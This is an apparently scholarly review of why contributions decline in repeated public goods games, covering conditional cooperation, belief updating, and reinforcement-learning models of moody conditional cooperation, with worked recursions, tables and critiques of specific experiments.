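Even if contribution tables are as similar across countries as Weber and colleagues found among students, differences in starting beliefs could last through a repeated game. Under the Zurich rule, a player's opening belief has only 18 percent of its original weight after three updates. But by then pessimistic players have given little in each round, which has lowered the averages that everyone else uses to update. Two groups with identical tables could therefore contribute very different amounts for many rounds because one began by expecting less.

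## Why do contributions fall when most players are willing to reciprocate?

In a meta-analysis of contribution-table experiments cited by Hausladen and colleagues, 61.3 percent of players were conditional cooperators, 10.4 percent were triangle contributors and 19.2 percent were free riders. Contributions still fall in almost every game with a known last round. Fischbacher and Gächter trace the fall to the conditional cooperators, most of whom want to give somewhat less than the others do. Even a small shortfall is enough to lower contributions over time, because each round's contributions shape what players expect in the next.

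### The group as a recursion

Suppose every player expects the others to repeat their last average, and responds to an average of m by giving a + k × m. The group's average then follows the rule

c_t = a + k × c_(t−1)

where a is what players give when the others gave nothing, and k is how much more they give for each extra token.

Perfect matchers have a = 0 and k = 1, so a group that starts at 8 tokens stays at 8 and a group that starts at 15 stays at 15. When each member of a fixed group of four gives the average of the other three, the group's total never changes, even if the players start at different levels. Contributions of 20, 10, 6 and 4, for example, converge to 10 each. Matching also makes the effect of a lapse permanent. If everyone gives 10 and one player gives nothing for one round, the total drops from 40 to 30 and the players settle at 7.5 each. Hausladen and colleagues recommend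 patience because Switchers often return to cooperation after a brief defection, if the others haven't given up by then.

When k is below 1, contributions converge to the same level wherever they start. That level satisfies c = a + k × c, so c = a/(1 − k). Each round multiplies the distance from that level by k.

For the average table in Zurich, a is 0.956 and k is 0.425. A group that starts at 8 tokens falls to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settles near 1.7 of the 20 tokens. A group that starts at 20 falls to 9.5, 5.0, 3.1 and 2.3, by which point it is only 0.4 tokens above the group that started at 8. To settle at 10 with the same a, players would need a k of about 0.90.

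### Slow beliefs delay the slide

Contributions fall by almost half in one round of this recursion, which is too fast. A straight line fitted to the Zurich students' contributions falls from 7.7 in round one to 2.0 in round ten. Unlike the players in the recursion, the students adjusted their beliefs slowly and gave a mixture of the contributions listed in their tables and what they expected from others. If everybody has the average table, the mixture that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated is −0.24 + 0.77 × belief.

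The table follows a group of identical players who begin by giving 8 and expecting 8.

| Round | Average table, expecting the last average again | Average table, slow beliefs | Mixture, expecting the last average again | Mixture, slow beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
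| 8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

With the mixture and slow beliefs, the group still gives 3.6 tokens in round six. Players who expected the last average again would be down to 1.4. Slow beliefs only delay the fall, though, and the mixture eventually takes the group to about zero. (That end point depends on a constant that the Zurich data pin down poorly.)

*Unraveling Public Good Games*, a paper on how players predict the end of the game, found even slower updating. In its experiment, players gave a large weight to their prior expectations and a small one to new information, and they did not foresee a drop in contributions in the last rounds. The paper links this slow updating to the survival of cooperation.

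### Six simulations

Fischbacher and Gächter did a similar calculation with a simulated player for each student. Each simulated player started with the student's contribution and belief from round one and met the same people in the same order. The researchers combined three ways of choosing a contribution with two ways of forming a belief.

| How the players choose | Expecting the last average again | Slow beliefs |
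|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives exactly what they expect from others | Stays at 8 | Stays near 8 |
| Everyone mixes their own table with their belief | Falls much faster than in the experiment | Falls about as in the experiment |
| Same, but everyone has the average table | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off |

The first row shows the effect of belief updating alone. If players match their beliefs exactly, contributions stay roughly stable under either rule, so growing pessimism can't be the source of the decline. The weights in the updating rule add up to slightly less than 1, which, taken literally, would reduce contributions by at most 14 percent over nine rounds, but Fischbacher and Gächter could not distinguish the sum from 1.

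In the left-hand column, players' beliefs have no lag, so the fall in the second row comes from how they respond to others. Adding beliefs that adjust slowly brings the simulation into line with the experiment. A regression of actual on simulated contributions has a slope of 1.00 and a constant of −0.04, where perfect agreement would give 1 and 0. This fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had estimated the rules from the same ten rounds. The rank correlation between simulated and actual contributions was 0.46.

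Removing the differences between players, as in the last row, changes little until the final rounds, when contributions stop falling in the simulated groups but keep falling in the real ones. The straight line used for the average table probably explains why the simulated contributions level off. The triangle contributors make the line overstate what people give when the others give almost nothing.

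Free riders' zeros are part of the average table and pull it down, so the last row does not show that free riders do no harm. Leaving out the 23 percent of students who wrote only zeros raises the average table to about 1.24 + 0.55 × the others' average. If players follow this rule and expect the previous round's average again, contributions fall from 8 to 5.7, 4.4 and 3.7, and level off near 2.8. This supports Fischbacher and Gächter's claim that contributions would fall without any free riders, and that free riders speed up the fall.

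### What happens when players see nothing

If imperfect matching causes the decline, contributions should hold up when players can't see what the others gave. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, tested this with 36 people in Bari. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with 50 units per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. In each round, they also guessed how much their two partners would give. Half learned after each round what their partners had given and what they themselves had earned, while the other half learned nothing until the end.

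The design separates three explanations. If players first give by mistake and then work out, by thinking about the game, that keeping the money pays better, contributions should fall with or without feedback. If players give early to encourage their partners, those without feedback should give the least, because partners who can't see contributions can't respond to them. Imperfect matching predicts a decline only among players who get feedback.

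The results fit imperfect matching. Players without feedback gave 41.4 percent of their endowment on average, with no detectable trend. Players with feedback started at 35.2 percent, gave about two percentage points less each round and averaged 24.4 percent. Among players with feedback, those who expected one more unit from each partner gave about 0.67 units more.

Players in both halves contributed less than they expected their partners to, by 8 to 10 percent of the endowment on average. This gap also appeared without feedback, but it didn't accumulate because players never learned that the others were also giving less than expected. With feedback, each disappointment lowered expectations for the next round. Players kept overestimating others' contributions until the end, and Neugebauer and colleagues think contributions would otherwise have fallen more steeply.

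The experiment is small, with 18 people in each half and only six independent groups among those who got feedback. Players without feedback saw neither their partners' contributions nor their own earnings, so the experiment can't rule out that players with feedback learned from their own payoffs.

The restart effect is evidence against the idea that players simply learn to free ride. When Andreoni stopped the game and unexpectedly restarted it, cooperation resumed. Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, found the same effect in a 20-round game with surprise restarts before rounds 11 and 16. People who had learned that giving loses money would have little reason to start giving again, but conditional cooperators would have a reason if they thought a fresh start might change what the others do.

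### Optimists and pessimists

Conditional cooperators also differ at the start in how much they expect others to contribute. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, found both optimists and pessimists among them. Pessimists contribute little and so look selfish, which the researchers call "conditional free-riding". Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that these different beliefs can lower contributions beyond the effects of imperfect matching and free riders.

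Differences in expectations alone can't make contributions fall. If everyone exactly matches the average of what the others gave in the previous round, the group's total stays the same because optimists come down by as much as pessimists go up. The total falls only if people respond more strongly when they have given more than the others than when they have given less, as Ashley and colleagues found in their reanalysis. Suppose two optimists start at 14 and two pessimists at 4, and players cut back by 60 percent of any excess over the others' average but never move up. The optimists see the others giving 7.3 on average and drop to 10. The group's average goes from 9 to 7, then 5.8, then 5.1, and approaches 4, the pessimists' starting contribution.

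In this example, the group's average contribution falls most when its members' contributions are furthest apart. Smith (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, found such a relation among 64 people who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 10 lab dollars each per round. When the standard deviation of a group's four contributions was one lab dollar higher, the change in its average contribution to the next round was 0.14 lab dollars lower. Changes in the group's average belief had no significant effect. The relation between spread and the change in contributions also held in data from several other experiments, including those of Andreoni and of Fischbacher and Gächter.

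Part of this relation might appear even if nobody responded to differences in contributions, because a group in which everybody gives nothing has no spread and its contributions can't fall any further.

Smith also found that beliefs affect contributions less than an ordinary regression implies. In that regression, each extra lab dollar a player expects others to contribute raises their own contribution by 0.77. The estimate falls to 0.39 after correcting for the reverse effect, in which giving one more lab dollar raises a player's expectation by 0.15. If the same correction applied in Zurich, Fischbacher and Gächter's weight of 0.67 on beliefs would be too high.

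Smith also found that a player's past beliefs did not help to predict their contributions, and that their past contributions did not help to predict their beliefs. Smith takes this as evidence against the view that contributions fall first and beliefs follow. But in Fischbacher and Gächter's account, a player's beliefs follow what the *others* gave, and Smith's equation for beliefs also includes the others' previous average, so the two accounts are closer than Smith suggests.

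### Cooperators who stop cooperating

The simulations assume that a person's table stays fixed while beliefs change. The students in Zurich filled in the table only once, but Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had participants fill it in every round.

Their 134 participants in Trento played a two-person game for ten rounds, with a new random partner each time. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100, and the other player received three times the transfer. One player moved first and the other responded. Before learning their role, participants chose a first move and a response to each possible first move. Someone who matched the first mover exactly wrote 0, 50 and 100 as their three responses.

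In round one, 67 percent of players chose some form of conditional cooperation, and 21.6 percent were selfish, giving nothing whatever the others gave. Andreozzi and colleagues called a player's first plan stable if it was also the player's most frequent plan in the last five rounds. By this measure, 77.1 percent of the selfish players were stable, against 48.5 percent of the imperfect conditional cooperators and 29.6 percent of those who began by matching exactly. The main change was that exact matching became less common and giving nothing became more common. Random switching among the 27 possible plans wouldn't produce such a consistent shift.

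Players' beliefs explained only part of the decline. After controlling for what players expected from others, the odds that someone chose a conditionally cooperative plan still fell by about a sixth per round. In the recursion, this means k fell during the game, which lowers a group's contributions even if everyone starts as a perfect matcher.

Andreozzi and colleagues offer three explanations. Conditional cooperators may be reciprocating other people's plans as well as their actions, and give up when they discover that many would contribute nothing even if others were generous. They may be selfish people who are slowly learning which choices earn them the most. Or they may cooperate early because they could meet the same people again, directly or through others, and stop as the game nears its end.

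To test the first explanation, the researchers showed some first movers their partner's whole plan. Conditional cooperation declined at the same rate with and without this information, which makes learning a more likely explanation than disappointment. This result doesn't rule out the third explanation, since the chance of meeting someone again was the same in both conditions.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from Zurich, where students who had already played ten rounds filled in tables as generous as those of newcomers. The difference may be that participants in Trento revised their plans after seeing each round's result. The Zurich data do contain a smaller change of the same kind. If everybody has the average table, the estimates imply that for each extra token students expected from the others, they gave about 0.75 tokens more in the first five rounds and 0.64 more in the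 last five.

### Why fixed groups can part ways

When an experimenter reshuffles groups every round, everyone in the session responds to much the same history, while members of a fixed group respond to their own group's history. How long a difference between fixed groups lasts depends on k. If two groups start 12 tokens apart, the gap is practically gone after nine rounds when k is 0.425, but it is still 7.6 tokens when k is 0.95.

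Contributions also depend on who is in the group. If three perfect matchers start at 20 in a group with one free rider, their contributions fall to 13.3, 8.9 and then 5.9, because one of each matcher's three partners always gives nothing. Four perfect matchers would stay at 20. If 23 percent of the population are free riders, about 35 percent of randomly formed groups of four contain none. Andreozzi and colleagues point to experiments that sorted players into like-minded groups, where cooperation among the non-selfish stayed high throughout. The average Zurich table without free riders would predict less cooperation than this, so sorted players probably match each other more closely than that table suggests.

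*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* looks for such separation outside the laboratory. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu had 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player had 12 lempiras per round, in a region where people earn about 50 lempiras a day. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so the marginal per capita return was the standard 0.4. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, so they had one less reason to stop giving near the end.

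The average contribution fell only slightly, from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, while the differences between players grew. After round three, contributions clustered around a low and a high level. In a statistical model that sorts decisions into two hidden states, the states averaged 4.09 and 9.05 lempiras, and players rarely moved between them. Of the players who started above the first-round average, 69 percent also ended above it, while 18 percent of those who started below climbed above it.

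The study also describes a critical mass. When about 60 percent of a village's players started by contributing more than 5.75 lempiras, the village had a roughly even chance of ending with high contributions, and that chance rose steeply as the percentage increased.

As in Amsterdam, lasting differences in generosity could produce much of this on their own, and the two states describe individual players, not groups. Players below 5.75 tended to raise their contributions and players above it tended to lower them, so contributions tended to move toward that level, as they do toward the resting point of the recursion. Noise alone can produce this pattern. The paper calls 5.75 a tipping point, but at a tipping point players would move away from that level in both directions.

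The argument that cooperation breaks down from within the group depends on how strongly players respond to one another, and the paper's estimates of this disagree. One regression, which allows for differences between players, groups and villages, shows almost no response to the previous average. Another uses the others' average from two rounds earlier to predict their average in the previous round, then relates the player's contribution to that prediction. Its estimated response is 1.008, or almost one for one.

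The researchers prefer the second estimate. It assumes that the average from two rounds ago affects a player only through the last round's average, which is doubtful in a fixed group. Players may remember more than one round, as the slowly changing beliefs in Zurich imply, and the others' earlier contributions were partly responses to the player's own.

### A term that pushes players away from the average

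The Honduran paper also has a theoretical model, in which the previous average enters in an unexpected way. A player's satisfaction depends on money, on a pleasure in giving that grows more slowly the more one gives, and on the term

−h × exp(−s × (c_t − m_(t−1))²)

Here c_t is the player's contribution, m_(t−1) is the others' previous average, and h and s are positive. The exponential peaks at 1 when the player gives the previous average, and shrinks toward zero as the contribution moves away from it in either direction. Because of the minus sign, the penalty is largest when the player matches the average. If s is 0.1, the penalty is h at the average, 0.41h at 3 lempiras from it and 0.03h at 6. The researchers call this "aversion to being at the norm", which is the opposite of conformity.

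Players split into two paths because this term has a minus sign. Without the term, everyone in the model would drift to the same contribution, the point where the pleasure of giving one more lempira equals its net cost of 0.6. With the term, players at that point can do better by giving slightly more or slightly less than everyone else, so some move up and others move down. This happens if the dislike of being average is strong enough to outweigh the diminishing pleasure of giving. With a plus sign, players would gain by matching each other and would stay together.

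This fits poorly with the paper's claim that players follow the previous average one for one, which it calls "norm updating". Both could be true if players kept a constant distance from the average, for example by always giving 3 lempiras more than the others. But then players would be using the previous average as a reference point without trying to match it. The paper doesn't test the repelling term against a simpler model that combines lasting differences between people with close matching, which would also keep contributions high in some groups and low in others.

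## How can a player who sees only its own payoff look like a conditional cooperator?

In all the models so far, players know or guess what the others gave, but they may not need to. In the standard game, each extra token in the others' average adds 1.2 tokens to a player's earnings, so a player's own payoff carries information about what the others gave. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) simulates players who know only what they did and earned in the last round. These players still give more, on average, after rounds in which the others gave more. The simulations also reproduce a second pattern, in which a player's response to the group depends on what the player did in the previous round.

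### Moody conditional cooperation

This second pattern comes from experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player earns most by defecting against a cooperator. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13-by-13 grid, with opposite edges joined so that everyone had eight neighbors. In each round, a volunteer made one choice that applied to all eight. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. Everyone then saw what their neighbors had chosen and earned.

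More than half of the volunteers cooperated at first, but only around 20 percent did after about 25 rounds. Volunteers who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbors had cooperated. For volunteers who had just defected, the chance of cooperating stayed flat or fell slightly as the number of cooperating neighbors rose. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

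A mixture of types could produce the same pattern, because the people who have just defected include most of the committed defectors, who ignore their neighbors. To test this, Grujić and colleagues excluded everyone who made the same choice in more than two thirds of rounds whatever the neighbors did. The pattern remained among the other 125 of the 169 volunteers. It disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbors after every round.

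### A learning rule with four branches

Ezaki and colleagues asked whether players could produce both patterns without following any rule about their neighbors. Their simulated players use a version of the Bush-Mosteller model, a form of aspiration learning. An action becomes more likely after a payoff above a fixed aspiration level and less likely after a payoff below it.

In the public goods version, each player starts a round with an endowment of 1, so a contribution of 0.8 corresponds to 16 of 20 tokens. A player has an intended contribution p. The actual contribution a is a random draw from a bell curve centered on p with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the simulation redraws any number below 0 or above 1. After the round, the player compares the payoff r with the aspiration level A. The result is a stimulus

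s = tanh[β × (r − A)]

The value of tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and always stays between −1 and 1. The stimulus is positive when the payoff is above the aspiration level and negative when it is below. The parameter β sets how strongly the player reacts to the difference. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, used this form of the stimulus earlier for two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

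A learner can repeat or avoid an action only if it is clear what counts as the same action. This is simple when the choice is to cooperate or defect, but a contribution can be any amount. Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a threshold X and treated contributions of at least X as high and all others as low. This gives four cases:

| Last contribution | Last payoff | New intended contribution | Direction |
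|---|---|---|---|
| High (a ≥ X) | At or above A | p + (1 − p) × s | Up |
| High (a ≥ X) | Below A | p + p × s | Down |
| Low (a < X) | At or above A | p − p × s | Down |
| Low (a < X) | Below A | p − (1 − p) × s | Up |

In each case, p moves part of the way toward 1 or toward 0, and the size of s determines how far. If s is 0.1, a satisfied high contributor's p moves a tenth of the way to 1.

### How the payoff reveals the average

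Ezaki and colleagues used the standard game, with four players and a multiplier of 1.6. With an endowment of 1, and f for the average contribution of the other three, a player earns

r = 1 − 0.6a + 1.2f

If nobody contributes, everyone earns 1. Suppose the aspiration level is also 1. A player who contributes a is then satisfied when 1.2f > 0.6a, or f > a/2, where f is the others' average contribution. A player who gave 0.8 is satisfied if the others averaged more than 0.4, while one who gave 0.2 needs them to average only more than 0.1. A fixed payoff target therefore acts as a threshold for the others' average contribution, and that threshold rises with the player's own contribution.

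The next table shows one round with β = 0.4 and A = 1. The high contributor intended to give 0.7 and gave 0.8, while the low contributor intended to give 0.3 and gave 0.2. The threshold X lies between their contributions.

| Others' average | High contributor's payoff | High contributor's new intention | Low contributor's payoff | Low contributor's new intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
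| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 1.84 | 0.20 |

When the others give 0.6, the high contributor earns 1.24, which is 0.24 above the aspiration level. The stimulus is tanh(0.096), or about 0.096, and the intended contribution rises from 0.7 to 0.73. When the others give 0.2, the payoff is 0.24 below the aspiration level and the intended contribution falls to 0.63. An observer would call this player a conditional cooperator, because its intended contribution rises by about a quarter of a token for each extra token the others give, compared with 0.425 tokens in the average Zurich table.

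The low contributor responds in the opposite way. If the others give 0.6, giving little earns a very high payoff, and the intended contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.23. The more the others give, the more strongly the player learns to give little. This moody pattern follows from the same four equations.

*Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) misdescribes this mechanism by presenting these agents as guided by the average contribution of the last round, "or in other words by social norms". The agents never see that average, though it affects what they earn. Whether a standard for one's own earnings should be called a norm is a separate question.

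### Which settings produce the pattern

The table also shows why the threshold X matters. If high and low contributors were equally common, their combined average would rise only from 0.45 when the others give nothing to 0.48 when the others give 0.8, which is hardly conditional cooperation. A lower threshold puts more contributions in the high category, where the response to the others is positive. In the simulations, groups of four played 25 rounds, with starting intentions spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.4 and A = 0.9, conditional cooperation was clear at X = 0.3 and 0.4 but weak at X = 0.5. Ezaki and colleagues found both patterns reliably when β was above about 0.2, A was at most 1, and X was between 0.1 and 0.4.

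The upper limit on A makes sense given the payoffs. If A is 1.5, a player who gave 0.2 is dissatisfied unless the others averaged at least 0.52. Partners who gave little would then push low contributors to give more.

The researchers also simulated the prisoner's dilemma with 100 players on a grid, each with four neighbors. In this game, p is the probability of cooperating, and players do the opposite of what they intend 20 percent of the time. Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating against a defector 0. The moody pattern appeared when A was between 0 and 1. At A = 2, players responded little to their neighbors and, when no neighbor had cooperated, were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the reverse of what people do. At A = −1, the pattern mostly disappears because every payoff is satisfactory, so players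 repeat whatever they did.

In both games, the learners' patterns changed little when up to half of the players were free riders who always defected. Adding these free riders separately is reasonable because the learning rule can't produce them in the public goods game. Even a learner whose intended contribution has dropped to 0 gives 0.16 on average, since the simulation discards the negative half of the bell curve.

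Replacing the grid with a random network or groups of five also left the results much the same. A follow-up, *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017), used the same equations to explain why fixed networks raise cooperation in some experiments and not in others. Players sat in a ring, and each cooperator paid a cost to give every neighbor a benefit. Fixed neighbors led to more cooperation than reshuffled ones when the benefit was six times the cost and each player had two neighbors, but not when the benefit was twice the cost. Earlier experiments with people had found the same.

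The model succeeds here on a question it was not built to answer. But the example with the larger benefit uses an aspiration level of 1, where mutual defection gives a payoff of 0 and mutual cooperation gives 5. Relative to the payoffs, that is higher than the range that produced the moody pattern, so the two results come from different settings.

### GRIM and Pavlov

When β is very large, the learner stops adjusting gradually and follows a fixed strategy. Which strategy it follows depends on where A lies among the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

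| Own last choice | Other's last choice | Payoff | Next choice if A is between 0 and 1 | Next choice if A is between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | Defect | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | Defect | Cooperate |

When A is in the lower range, the player follows a strategy called GRIM, which starts by cooperating and defects forever once the other player defects. When A is in the higher range, the strategy is Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last choice if the payoff was satisfactory and switches otherwise. The two differ only after mutual defection, when a GRIM player is satisfied and keeps defecting, while a Pavlov player is dissatisfied and switches to cooperating.

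The simulations favor GRIM, although theorists have long favored Pavlov as a route to cooperation between two players. Their reason is that two Pavlov players who fall into mutual defection both switch back to cooperating. After defecting, a moody player makes the same choice whether the last payoff was 5 or 1. A learner would switch to cooperation after both payoffs only if A were above 5, but then mutual cooperation would be unsatisfactory too. The learner must therefore keep defecting after both, which requires A to be below 1.

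Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to behave like noisy GRIM players as protection against those who never cooperate. Against a constant defector, a Pavlov player alternates between cooperating and defecting, earning 0 and 1 in turn, while a GRIM player earns 1 every time after the first loss. The simulations don't test this evolutionary explanation.

A GRIM strategy with random errors but no learning did not reproduce the patterns, so the gradual adjustment matters. Part of the reason may be that a fixed strategy's response jumps at a threshold instead of changing smoothly. With A = 0.5 and four neighbors, a GRIM player who has just cooperated is satisfied if at least one neighbor cooperated, and additional cooperators don't change its response.

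Aspiration levels may also change over time, as Simon thought they do. Masuda and Nakamura let A move toward the player's recent payoffs. Two such learners mostly cooperated with each other as long as A moved slowly and β was large, above about 2.7 with the payoffs in the table. Ezaki and colleagues kept A fixed and used much smaller values of β.

### Does the learner reproduce the decline?

In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell over about the first 20 rounds and then leveled off, roughly as in the experiments. Defectors earn more than cooperators, so they are more satisfied, and the model reinforces defection more strongly than cooperation.

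The public goods version is less reassuring, because contributions start to fall only as the threshold X nears the range where conditional cooperation becomes weak. Suppose four players all intend to give half their endowment, close to where real groups start, with the paper's values of β = 0.4 and A = 0.9. From the equations, their average intended contribution after one round is about 0.54 if X is 0.3, 0.51 if X is 0.4 and 0.48 if X is 0.5. At X = 0.3, about 85 percent of contributions count as high and most of them earn the player enough to be satisfied, so the group learns to give more.

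Free riders can reverse this rise. With X = 0.3 and two free riders in the group, the other two players' average intention drops to about 0.49, but with one free rider it still rises. In real groups, contributions usually decline whatever the group's composition. The settings that best reproduce how players respond to each other therefore don't explain why contributions fall, at least in a group that starts at an intermediate level.

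Language models playing the prisoner's dilemma have the opposite problem. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, replaced the people in an earlier experiment on a grid of 625 players with nine open-weight models. In the model that came closest to the human data, cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. But after defecting, the slope of the agents' response to their neighbors on the fixed grid was the reverse of the human one, and the mismatch was generally larger still after cooperating. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but did not fix the responses.

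Matching the group's average over time is therefore poor evidence that a model describes individual players. A rule that captures how individuals respond can also get the trend wrong.

### Learners who watch their neighbors

Ezaki and colleagues were not the first to connect reinforcement learning with moody conditional cooperation. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, gave their players the moody rule from the start and asked how its parameters would change with experience. A player who defected last time cooperates with probability q. A player who cooperated last time cooperates again with probability

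p × x + r

where x is the share of neighbors who cooperated. (In this formula, p is the slope of the response and r its starting point, not the intended contribution and the payoff.) These players need to see what their neighbors did. They then adjust q, p and r according to whether their payoffs meet an aspiration level.

Cimini and Sánchez compared this with six other ways of adjusting the parameters, in simulations of 1,000 players. Under four of them, players copied neighbors based on how much those neighbors earned. Under another, they copied a random neighbor, and under the last, they moved toward the best reply to what their neighbors had just done. The best-reply rule always led to full defection. The copying rules often did too. When they didn't, either the level of cooperation depended on the network or the parameters never settled at consistent values.

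Only reinforcement learning gave results like those of the experiments. With an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30 percent of players cooperated on every kind of network, and the parameters settled close to the values estimated from people. When aspiration levels changed with experience, cooperation was around 20 percent. Cimini and Sánchez also found similar results with a mix of reinforcement learning and best reply, as long as reinforcement learning had the larger weight.

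Ezaki and colleagues object that the moody pattern is built into this model. After cooperating twice in a row, or cooperating and then defecting, a player adjusts p and r by the same formula, which shrinks the gap between them by the same proportion each time. After enough rounds, p and r are practically equal, and the probability of cooperating again becomes p × (x + 1). For any nonzero p, this is twice as high when all the neighbors cooperate as when none do. So any player who still sometimes cooperates after cooperating will look like a conditional cooperator.

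The objection weakens the claim to explain where moody behavior comes from, but not the comparison between learning rules. All seven rules started from the same moody behavior, and only one kept it stable at a realistic level of cooperation.

The built-in rule also helps explain why the two studies disagree about aspirations. Cimini and Sánchez's learners do best in the Pavlov range, where mutual defection is unsatisfactory. Their rule already makes players respond differently after cooperating and after defecting, so the aspiration level only has to keep cooperation from dying out, which it does by making players dissatisfied with mutual defection. In the model of Ezaki and colleagues, that difference has to come from the aspiration level, and an aspiration level in the Pavlov range produces the wrong difference.

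Later work has mostly moved to Q-learning, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe as more influential than the early Bush-Mosteller model. A Q-learner estimates how much each action will earn in each situation, both now and in future rounds. What it can learn depends on how the modeler defines a situation. According to Zheng and colleagues, most studies of public goods games include only the player's own past actions, and some more recent ones add the neighbors' actions. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) reports that reinforcement learners often respond to their neighbors gradually. It also describes a hump-shaped pattern, in which cooperators start to defect when nearly everyone around them cooperates, much like the triangle contributors in the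 table experiments.

### A test with 200 students

Simulations can show that a rule is enough to produce a pattern, but people may produce it in some other way. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with 200 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Every student played 20 rounds each of a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma, in groups of four. Half of the students played the prisoner's dilemma first. Half stayed in the same group throughout each game, and the other half got new partners every round. The students did not know how many rounds there would be. They had 25 yen (about 20 US cents) per round, and the public goods game had the usual multiplier of 1.6. Before each decision, the screen showed what every current member of the group had chosen and earned in the previous round.

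Contributions declined in both games. In the public goods game, students' contributions correlated with the others' previous average, at 0.55 in fixed groups and 0.21 in reshuffled groups. Students who had given more than half of their endowment gave more in the next round than those who had given less.

But the moody pattern differed from the one in the earlier experiments, because students who had given little also gave more when the others had given more, with a correlation of 0.33 in fixed groups and 0.21 in reshuffled ones. In the fixed groups of the public goods game, high contributors responded more strongly than low contributors, which is a weak version of moodiness. In the prisoner's dilemma, students' last choice changed how often they cooperated but not how strongly they responded to others, and in reshuffled groups they did not respond to others at all.

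The aspiration model predicts a falling response for the low contributor in the worked round, but the students did not show one. Horita and colleagues still found that simulations of the fitted model matched the students' pattern. In the public goods game, this could be because the researchers estimated the model's threshold X from the data but separated high from low contributors at half. If X is well below half, many contributions plotted as low are high in the model.

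The researchers compared four models. In the first, players respond only to the others' last average. The second adds the player's own last contribution and lets the response to the others' average depend on it, as moody conditional cooperation requires. The third is the Bush-Mosteller model. The fourth, the Roth-Erev model, gives each action a score that grows with the payoffs it has earned, and players choose actions with higher scores more often. The table shows each model's Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better, and values can be compared only within a row.

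| Game and groups | Others' average only | Moody | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, reshuffled | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, reshuffled | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |

The model based only on the others' average did worst in all four cases. The moody model was best in the fixed public goods groups, and a reinforcement learning model was best in the other three cases. Horita and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning describes the students about as well as the moody rule does, and may be the process behind it. All the models were fairly imprecise, and even the better ones typically missed a student's contribution by about 7 yen out of 25 in the fixed public goods groups.

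The researchers also tried directional learning, in which a player who earned well after raising or lowering the contribution moves it in the same direction again. It fitted the public goods data worse than all four models in the table. It had also failed to produce either kind of conditional cooperation in simulations by Ezaki and colleagues.

The estimated aspiration level is a bigger problem for the theory than the fit. In both games and both kinds of groups, it was below 10 yen, the least that a student could earn in a round. The fitted player is therefore satisfied by every outcome, so whatever it did becomes more likely, and the payoff only determines by how much. In the simulated groups, generous players cut back because low payoffs disappointed them. That was half of the explanation for conditional cooperation, and it doesn't apply to the fitted player.

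A player like this acts mostly out of habit. The Roth-Erev model is similar, since all payoffs are positive and an action's score grows whenever the player chooses it. Both models also use a student's whole history of choices, while the moody model uses only the previous round. If some students are consistently generous and others consistently stingy, a model that uses more history will fit better even if payoffs don't influence anyone. The advantage of the learning models was largest in the reshuffled prisoner's dilemma, where students did not respond to others. A version of these models in which every payoff had the same effect would show how much of the fit comes from habit, but Horita and colleagues did not include one.

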